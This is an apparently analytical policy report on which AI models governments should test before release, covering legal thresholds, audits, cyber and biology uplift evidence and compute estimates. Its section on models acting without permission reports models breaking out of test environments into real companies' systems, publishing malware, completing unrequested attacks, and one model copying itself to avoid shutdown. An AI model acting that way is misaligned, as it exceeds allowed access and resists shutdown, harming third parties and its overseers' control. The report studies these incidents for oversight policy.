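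A draft bill that Senate negotiators were discussing in September is narrower. It would let the government block unsafe models, but only those with the most advanced capabilities, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

A few words can turn a fixed threshold into one that depends on what other models already do. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes weapons assistance "not otherwise publicly available", according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Trahan. Once one model on public sale gives that assistance, a lawyer could argue that the same assistance from a second model falls outside the definition.

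Neither Gottheimer's bill nor Schiff's has much chance of becoming law before this Congress ends in January, when unpassed bills lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But AP notes that Trump has opposed anything that might hold the industry back. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Even with every Democrat in favor, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, sees bipartisan openings but calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain.

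### More models every year

The main objection to a fixed level is that more models cross it every year as other developers catch up. A threshold that covers two developers today might cover ten in a few years.

The table shows an invented example. Each developer with models above the danger level releases four models a year, and a full review takes one team 20 working days. In the last column, one model in four gets a full review and the others get a three-day repeat test.

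| Year | Developers above the level | Models to test | Team-days with full reviews only | Team-days with repeat tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 160 | 58 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 400 | 145 |
| 3 | 10 | 40 | 800 | 290 |

Repeat tests cut the work by almost two-thirds, but it still grows fivefold in two years. To stop that growth, officials would have to raise the level of danger that triggers testing or keep making the review lighter.

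The harm from a backlog would depend on the law. Under the American AI Security Act, developers could release models that the NSA hadn't finished testing, so requiring tests for more models wouldn't mean more got tested, and the public would bear the risk. If a law required approval before release, developers and their customers would have to wait for unfinished reviews, unless the law also set a deadline. A long wait would probably hurt small developers most.

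Raising the level would shorten the queue, but a long queue isn't a good enough reason to raise it. If officials chose the level because models above it can help someone kill a lot of people, having forty such models to test doesn't make any of them safer. Better defences might reduce the danger, so officials could raise the cyber level once hospitals have fixed the kinds of flaw that a 2026 model can find, and keep the biology level where it is until defences there catch up.

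Someone also needs the power to raise the threshold. Under the 2025 Energy Department bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, Biometric Update reports. That protects the rule from an official under pressure from companies, but an outdated threshold could stay in force for years. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Moran, covers reporting rather than testing, but it lets a cabinet secretary set "capability or other thresholds" by regulation. A testing law could do the same, which would make changes faster but give companies a good reason to lobby the secretary.

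### A short repeat test

Supporters of a fixed level can also agree that a model needs some testing without agreeing that it needs 30 days. Drug regulators do something similar. The maker of a generic drug doesn't have to repeat all the original trials, but it must show that its product matches the original.

A short test of an AI model could start from the full review of a similar one. Officials would check that the new model is no stronger in any of the dangerous fields, then spend most of their time on its safeguards and its behaviour when it works alone, since these are likely to differ. They could skip the long search for the limits of its ability unless an early result looked odd. An open-weight model would need more time, because the testers would have to retrain it.

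Deciding which models qualify is difficult. A developer that wants a quick launch will say that its new model closely resembles one the government has already reviewed. Officials can check that claim with a few hard tasks in each dangerous field, but they can miss a skill that takes more effort to bring out. Fully reviewing a random sample of supposedly similar models would make a false claim riskier for developers.

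A model from a different developer is a harder case even when its scores match those of the model already reviewed. Its training data and filters may differ, so reviewers can learn little from the earlier review about how it fails. The short test would work best for a new version from the same company with the same safeguards.

Officials should also compare each new model with the last one that went through a full review. If they compare it with the last one that had only a short test, a series of small improvements can again add up to a large one that nobody has examined.

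## The case for overseeing developers instead of testing each release

Even with short repeat tests, officials have to decide for each release whether it needs a full review. Supporters of a third position think governments should instead decide which developers to oversee, then look at everything those developers do. They argue that the danger depends on how a company builds, guards and uses all its models.

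### What a release test misses

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's safety and security practices as a whole. They argue that risk comes from digital systems, computing hardware and governance together, so someone who studies one model in isolation can draw the wrong conclusion. For example, a tester might find that a new model's filters stop 98 per cent of harmful requests without learning that the company keeps the model's parameters on a badly protected server. A thief could copy the parameters and run the model without the filters.

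Models from one company also tend to share weaknesses. If the company's filter team is too small, its flagship and its budget model will probably both have weak filters. Officials who test each release may find the same fault several times without finding the cause.

Release tests come too late for models that a company uses itself. Suppose a developer runs a new model internally for four months before launch, and officials review it in the last 30 days. For the first three months, the model works on the company's own systems without any review. If the company never releases it, officials never test it.

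Developers do use unreleased models in this way. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it reported that early versions had helped its staff improve the training of later ones. The Hyperdimensional newsletter's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, which quotes that report, says the public is relying mostly on faith in the companies for such work to go well, but doubts that policymakers could design good standards for it.

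Models still need testing under developer oversight, because even a careful developer can build one with a dangerous skill that nobody expected. Brundage and colleagues therefore combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with extra reviews after major changes, including new releases. An incremental model could prompt an extra review without being a capability jump.

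Auditors today also have to take much on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces the bill's contents to a framework the company published in June. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

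These developers would have to test their models for serious risks and publish reports on new models. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each company and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. A large developer would therefore test an incremental model itself, but because outside reviews are periodic, the model might be on sale for months before an evaluator reviewed it.

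A strong model from a small developer could receive no oversight. A company with $400 million in AI revenue and $900 million in research spending would fall below both limits, however capable its model was. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

The draft gives the government little power to stop a release. The Commerce Department could block a model only with an order from a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

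In June, Anthropic wanted governments to be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Imminent harm is much harder to prove than significant risk, because a cheap model with poor safeguards might make a deadly attack more likely over the next two years without making any one attack imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

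### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill sorts developers into tiers. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary by Amuse on X, describes the tiers in some detail and raises concerns about the bill's effect on new companies.

Large developers would publish a safety framework, and independent auditors would check each year whether they had followed it. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed private body, called an independent verification organisation, to judge whether the framework was good enough. Its assessment would cover models used only inside the company. A developer counts as very large if it has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months.

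Compliance audits and verification organisations could treat an incremental model very differently. Suppose a company's framework says that small upgrades need no new safety tests. An auditor who checks only compliance would have to pass the company even if it had released five small, untested upgrades that year, while a verification organisation could object to the rule itself.

Smaller developers would have lighter duties. Under the discussion draft that preceded the bill, they only had to publish a transparency report with each release, report critical incidents within 15 days and be accountable for knowingly false statements, according to *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*. The article also describes a gap that would let rich companies with no revenue, such as Ilya Sutskever's start-up Safe Superintelligence, avoid the full audits.

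The draft counted a company as a "frontier developer" only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison with state laws. The FRONTIER Act's top tier has a similar gap, because it requires a company to pass both the revenue test and the spending test.

Trahan has been reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Her new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, so auditors would review some of the models that customers never see.

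### Resident evaluators and annual audits

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. The act would place government evaluators inside developers to test models before internal as well as external deployment. At a company where they already worked, evaluators would test an incremental model before employees could use it widely, and they would know its predecessors well. A new company could still surprise them with a strong first model, because officials have to know about a company before they can send anyone there.

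Illinois SB 315 takes a lighter approach and requires annual independent audits from 2028. These audits can cover incremental models, but they aren't timed to model releases. A developer that launched a cheap model a month after one audit could sell it for eleven months before the next. If Illinois limits the audits by revenue, as California and New York limit their rules for "large frontier developers", they would not cover a strong model from a company with few sales.

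Federal law could also displace Illinois's audits. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would override new state laws on third-party auditing, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Trahan's revision would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so Illinois could keep its audits if they were at least as strict.

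### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (which has since appeared under the name of its parent, SpaceX). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments to four layers of control.

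The first layer is monitoring models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to gain unauthorized access to technical systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives their reports. The accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

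In principle, the accord covers incremental models from its signatories, since the monitoring doesn't depend on how much a model improves. But it doesn't require anyone to test a particular model before release, and a company could meet its commitments with an auditor who never examines its cheaper models. The accord also doesn't cover small developers or every large one. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, hasn't signed it.

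The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the companies must have minimum standards for their internal controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The first auditors may therefore start work before there are agreed standards for them to check.

### Which developers should count?

A rule for developers also needs a threshold, and a company's size is a poor guide to the danger of its models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested after vetoing a state AI safety bill.

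They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models showed that a small developer can be very influential. A threshold based on the number of employees could miss even leading American AI companies, which are small by ordinary business measures, and could catch a large company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

Anthropic's limits avoid that last mistake by counting only AI-related revenue and research spending, but they don't solve the DeepSeek problem. Another problem is that a company earns money from a model only after releasing it, so a start-up may release its first dangerous model before it has any income to count.

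The table applies three tests to four invented developers, all of which train models above 10²⁵ FLOP and have spent at the same rate for three years. The middle test comes from an earlier Anthropic proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, which suggested thresholds of roughly $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending.

| Developer | Revenue per year | AI research spending per year | Anthropic's 2026 framework | Anthropic's earlier example | FRONTIER Act's top tier |
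|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established leader | $20bn | $15bn | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Rich start-up with no product | $0 | $1.5bn | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Mid-sized seller of models | $300m | $700m | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Efficient newcomer | $20m | $100m | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Anthropic's test, which a developer can meet through either revenue or spending, covers the rich start-up. All three tests miss the efficient newcomer, and limits low enough to catch it would also cover many harmless companies.

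Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to choose a threshold that fits their aim. They thought that exempting small firms by head count or revenue might suit a government that wanted to protect start-ups. If the aim is to prevent misuse, they recommended looking at what a company's models can do in the relevant tests. That would mean testing at least some models from developers of every size.

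Company size has practical advantages as a threshold. A developer usually knows its revenue and budget long before it knows how a new model will score, so it can prepare for oversight. Officials can also check financial figures against accounts. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule may fail if companies alone decide whether it applies to them, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York.

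### The case against a government gate

Some supporters of company audits don't want developers to need government consent to release a model. OpenAI takes roughly this position. In June it opposed government-controlled access as "the long-term default", and in September one of its top executives endorsed required third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Private audits would leave OpenAI freer to choose its launch dates, so it has a commercial reason to prefer them.

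Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* goes into more detail. Its author worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and stresses that the views aren't OpenAI's. The author mainly complains that neither companies nor officials knew what a developer had to do to win approval. The author predicted that officials, with no standard to apply, would say "no" to every request for a general release.

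That prediction was too pessimistic, since officials let the public use both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within weeks, before completing the August framework. But each company had to negotiate separately, so the complaint about unknown requirements still stands. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that an unpublished standard causes a similar problem for companies that officials haven't briefed, because they would have to decide whether to volunteer for a process they couldn't read about.

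The author also doubted that the government had the expertise. Officials had dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and the rest of the staff had reportedly spent much of the spring under a stop-work order. (CAISI did still evaluate GPT-5.6 in June.) Trahan argues that the government can't verify every model, "nor should it try", and that it should instead accredit private organisations to work inside the companies, as quoted by thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*.

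Officials could also use the power to block releases to punish a developer. The administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, four months before it forced the company to suspend its newest models. No public evidence shows that the first dispute caused the second, but outsiders can't rule it out when officials don't have to publish their reasons.

These objections are stronger for incremental models than for flagships. If officials are short of staff and standards, requiring approval for every small upgrade would worsen the delays and give them more chances to use their discretion badly.

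### Who chooses and pays the auditors?

Gottheimer's objection that private auditors lack security clearances is hard to answer. The NSA's cyber benchmark is classified, so an auditor without clearance can't run a model against it or learn what score matters. The government could clear some auditors, or it could run the classified tests itself and leave the review of company practices to the private sector. Under the second option, officials would still have to decide which models to test.

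Critics also doubt that auditors can be independent of their customers. Safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That rules out the most direct form of influence, but an auditor that gets a third of its income from each of three customers still has a financial reason to avoid losing any of them.

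Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed and promotes the model of independent verification used in the FRONTIER Act, expects competition to make licensed verifiers improve their methods. The government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved poor. But competition might also lower standards if developers could choose the most lenient verifier. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts to prevent this, along with waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

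There may be too few developers to sustain a healthy market for private assessors. Because there are about five frontier companies, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute adds that government review before release would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

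Either system would have to recruit people whom AI companies also want. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, drawn by pay that universities can't match. Governments have the same difficulty. Private auditors could offer higher salaries, but much of the money would come from the companies they audit.

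## How dangerous are models behind the frontier?

Whether governments or private auditors do the testing, how much effort they should spend on models behind the frontier depends on how much harm those models can do. Researchers have measured this potential harm best for hacking. In biology, they have run a few trials with human volunteers. For models that act without permission, the evidence comes mostly from incident reports and simulations.

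### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones and has models attack it. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average over ten attempts and never finished. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

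OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 within weeks, and it also finished 3 times out of 10. A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 times, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

A government that tested only capability jumps would have tested Mythos Preview but could have skipped GPT-5.5, which only matched Mythos Preview on this range. AISI did test GPT-5.5. Unlike Mythos Preview, which was restricted, GPT-5.5 went on sale to ordinary customers. If attackers could get past its safeguards, which the range doesn't measure, its release added more risk than the release of Mythos Preview.

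Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 is on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. That is a fair point against the more alarming claims about Mythos. But it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would have been harmless without its safeguards, and a government would want to know that before deciding not to test the next model like it.

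The range is also easier to attack than a real company's network. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access.

Ten attempts per model are too few to tell whether GPT-5.5 was level with the later version of Mythos Preview or well behind it. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and 6 in 10 with a rate of about 26 to 88 per cent.

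### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI made the estimate by matching each open model to the closed model with the most similar performance, then counting the months between their releases. It used 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which gives the figure of nearly seven months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

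Both open models had matched closed models from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI doesn't claim that open developers will repeat the jump those two made on the same schedule. An early sign came within weeks, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, with plans to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together between those dates, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the attack on The Last Ones in one of ten attempts.

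| Model | Weights | Released or announced | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview (first version) | Closed | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that could occasionally finish the network, came little more than three months after the first model to finish it. Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed. By other measures, Kimi K3 was much further behind. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps on the network. The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the V8 engine. The top models were able to run code of their own choosing on about 20 of them, while Kimi K3 could not do so on any.

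The averages can mislead. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 got about equally far, but only Kimi K3 ever finished, and an attacker who wants the whole network cares about finishing. At a success rate of one in ten, seven independent attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. (In a real network, the failed attempts might alert somebody.)

How much risk Kimi K3 added depends on what attackers could already use. It trailed the American frontier models, but their public versions had safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks that testers requested. For attackers blocked by the American safeguards, the relevant comparison is with GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 beat it by six steps on the network and by 32 per cent to 24 per cent on ExploitBench. A model behind the frontier can therefore still be a clear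 improvement on what some attackers can get, and the reported American exemption for open-weight models covers models like Kimi K3.

AISI met little more resistance from the earlier open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers simply asked again. A lower price also lets someone make more attempts. At advertised rates, a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs.

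Those 71 attempts help only if the model can sometimes complete every step, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was itself behind the cyber frontier. Cheap computing still helps a model that is nearly good enough. In tests of seven models, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each tenfold increase in the compute used to run them improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau.

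AISI warns that this evidence does not support conclusions about other capabilities. A model six months behind the frontier in hacking might be two years behind in biology, or not behind at all.

### Uneven skill in biology

Beam, an open-weight model that Reflection AI released in November 2026, illustrates that warning. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares it with 12 other open models on four sets of biology questions. The table shows Beam's results alongside the scores that Reflection AI uses as a reference for human experts.

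| Subject of the questions | Beam | Best of the other 12 | Human-expert reference | Beam's rank among 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 33% | 8th |
| Advanced biology research | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 14% | 8th |
| Virology | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
| Human pathogens | 61% | 60.7% (GLM-5.2) | 31% | 1st |

Beam ranked in the middle of the field in general biology but first on pathogens that worry biosecurity experts. Its lead was tiny, with five models within one percentage point, but an official who looked only at the general scores would have expected Beam to do worse on pathogens.

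All 13 models beat the expert reference on pathogens, and the lowest scored 48.3 per cent. If an attacker can already download a dozen such models, one more adds little knowledge. This is the most persuasive form of the marginal-risk argument. Reflection released Beam on that basis, having judged that it would make no material difference to the threat from biological weapons compared with similar open models.

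The 13 models differed much more in how often they refused. Beam refused 64.6 per cent of requests that a general user shouldn't get help with, Muse Glimmer 77.1 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B 61.3 per cent. The other ten each refused at most 35.9 per cent. However, users can retrain any of the 13 models to stop refusing.

### What novices can do with the help

High scores on written questions don't prove that a model can help a beginner make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this question, held in a laboratory in summer 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet without AI models or the internet plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

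Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

This null result does not rule out a large benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but there were so few successes that the trial lost most of its statistical power. They calculated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 per cent interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

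Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group completed the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

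The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers don't explain the weak effect. But the laboratory was already equipped, nobody had to obtain materials in secret, and all the participants were novices. A trained biologist might get more help from the same model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial is more informative about weaker incremental models than about those near the frontier. The leading models of mid-2025 are now well behind it. A cheap model from late 2026 that only matches them would probably not turn many beginners into competent virologists, which is some reason to give it low priority for testing. But a model just behind the current leaders may be much better than anything the trial's participants used.

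Models of the same generation made a much larger difference to work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't using the models' full capabilities. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

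Both studies compare AI with no AI, so the factor of 4.16 measures what AI models add as a class. The marginal risk of the next model could be close to zero even if it quadruples a novice's accuracy compared with no AI.

Few studies compare weaker and stronger versions of the same product. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one such trial, of two models that Anthropic launched together in 2025. Claude Opus 4 improved participants' results by a factor of 2.53, and the cheaper Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70, but there was no test of whether the gap could be due to chance. Two of the other studies listed, one with 15 teams and one with 100 people, found no significant benefit from older models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the laboratory evidence mixed.

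Reflection's trial of Beam comes closest to measuring marginal risk directly, because its comparison group used another AI model. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Experts wrote the scoring scheme, and nobody carried out the plans.

The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But 8 of the 10 people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did 9 of the 10 with Beam. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total, and without that person the two groups would look much alike. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference isn't statistically significant, but still concludes that neither model materially helps novices. The trial doesn't support that conclusion, because it had no group without AI and so can't show how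 much either model helped. It is also not reassuring that one person in ten did far better than the rest when the subject is a pandemic virus.

Measuring each model against the latest open one also lets small increases in danger add up. Kimi K3 becomes the standard for Beam even if no one has judged Kimi K3 safe.

### Models that act without permission

Models can cause harm without an attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents and found six in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

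Three models were responsible. All of them were doing hacking exercises, and their instructions stated that they had no internet access. They did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, broke into one company's systems in four runs and reached a database of real customer or business records. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this didn't make it stop. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that it might be on the real internet but convinced itself that it wasn't. An unreleased research model, the newest of the three, broke into another company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

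Anthropic is rightly cautious about this apparent evidence that older models behave worse. The exercises were different and went wrong in different ways, each involved only one model, and nobody designed them as a comparison. The four runs by Opus 4.7 all involved the same exercise, so they are repeats of one situation rather than four separate signs of bad character. If older models do behave worse, a government that tests only the newest flagships would be testing the wrong models.

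A more controlled comparison, however, found that the stronger model more often completed attacks nobody had requested. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed such an attack on simulated targets outside the exercise. The weaker GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent.

Part of that gap may reflect skill. Testers can count only the attacks a model is able to complete, so a weaker model with the same inclinations would score lower. Reflection found a similar effect in tests of Beam and several other models on 16 simulated office and engineering jobs, each with an opportunity to escape some form of control. In one job, Beam learned that its operators would shut it down before it could finish and began copying itself elsewhere so that a copy could do the work. It usually acknowledged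 that this was against the rules. Several other models never tried to copy themselves, but the transcripts show that some of them hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work.

A low rate of bad behaviour can mean that a model respects limits or that it hasn't found a workaround. An incremental model that plans slightly better than its predecessor might start to find workarounds. On present evidence, capability doesn't predict behaviour well enough for officials to exempt a model because it is weaker or trust one because it is newer.

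OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports testing new versions of familiar models. The company had planned to release the model publicly in October. It shelved the model in September because in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within the scope it had been given, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. The name suggests an update to Astra rather than a new generation, though companies choose their own version numbers. OpenAI's own tests were enough to stop the release, but a government that had already tested Astra and looked only for a further jump in capability might have let the update through.

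A government test shortly before release would not have prevented the intrusions that Anthropic found, because they happened during testing. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic discovered them only in July. The company says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, so the incidents are weaker evidence of what customers would experience.

Testing more models could cause more accidents of this kind, since government testers also test models with safeguards removed. Anthropic now wants test environments to meet the same security standard as any other system its models run in. It also thinks clearer instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude from going onto the internet.

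## Thresholds based on training compute

Most lawmakers who want a rule for choosing which models to examine have based it on training compute, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Test results aren't available yet at that point.

### How to estimate training compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, with about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds about four more operations per parameter for each token, to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens.

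*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, applies this formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 6 gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the formula's result was only about 6 per cent too low.

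Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count in the formula. DeepSeek said that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion were active for each token, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total.

A second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed they reach, typically 20 to 60 per cent. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, they would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 18 days and reach Llama's total in about 67. When some inputs are guesses, the two methods' estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, which is enough to put a model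 on either side of a threshold.

Compute appeals to lawmakers mainly because developers can estimate it before training a model. Erben and colleagues think a developer can do this with high confidence in the last two weeks before the main training run, when it has committed its chips and settled the model's design. A compute threshold also doesn't require anyone to agree on what to test or how. It tends to spare small companies, since large training runs are expensive, and cloud providers could in principle check the figures without seeing the model. In practice, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the European, American and British approaches have all relied on self-reporting by developers.

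### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act leaves most of this testing to the developer, so exceeding the threshold has a different effect from being selected by CAISI or AISI. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the 10²⁵ threshold as in force in September 2026.

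Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. The developer can contest the presumption that the model belongs in the class by arguing that its capabilities don't "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The developer must prove this, and its duties continue while officials decide. Good safeguards are not grounds for an exemption.

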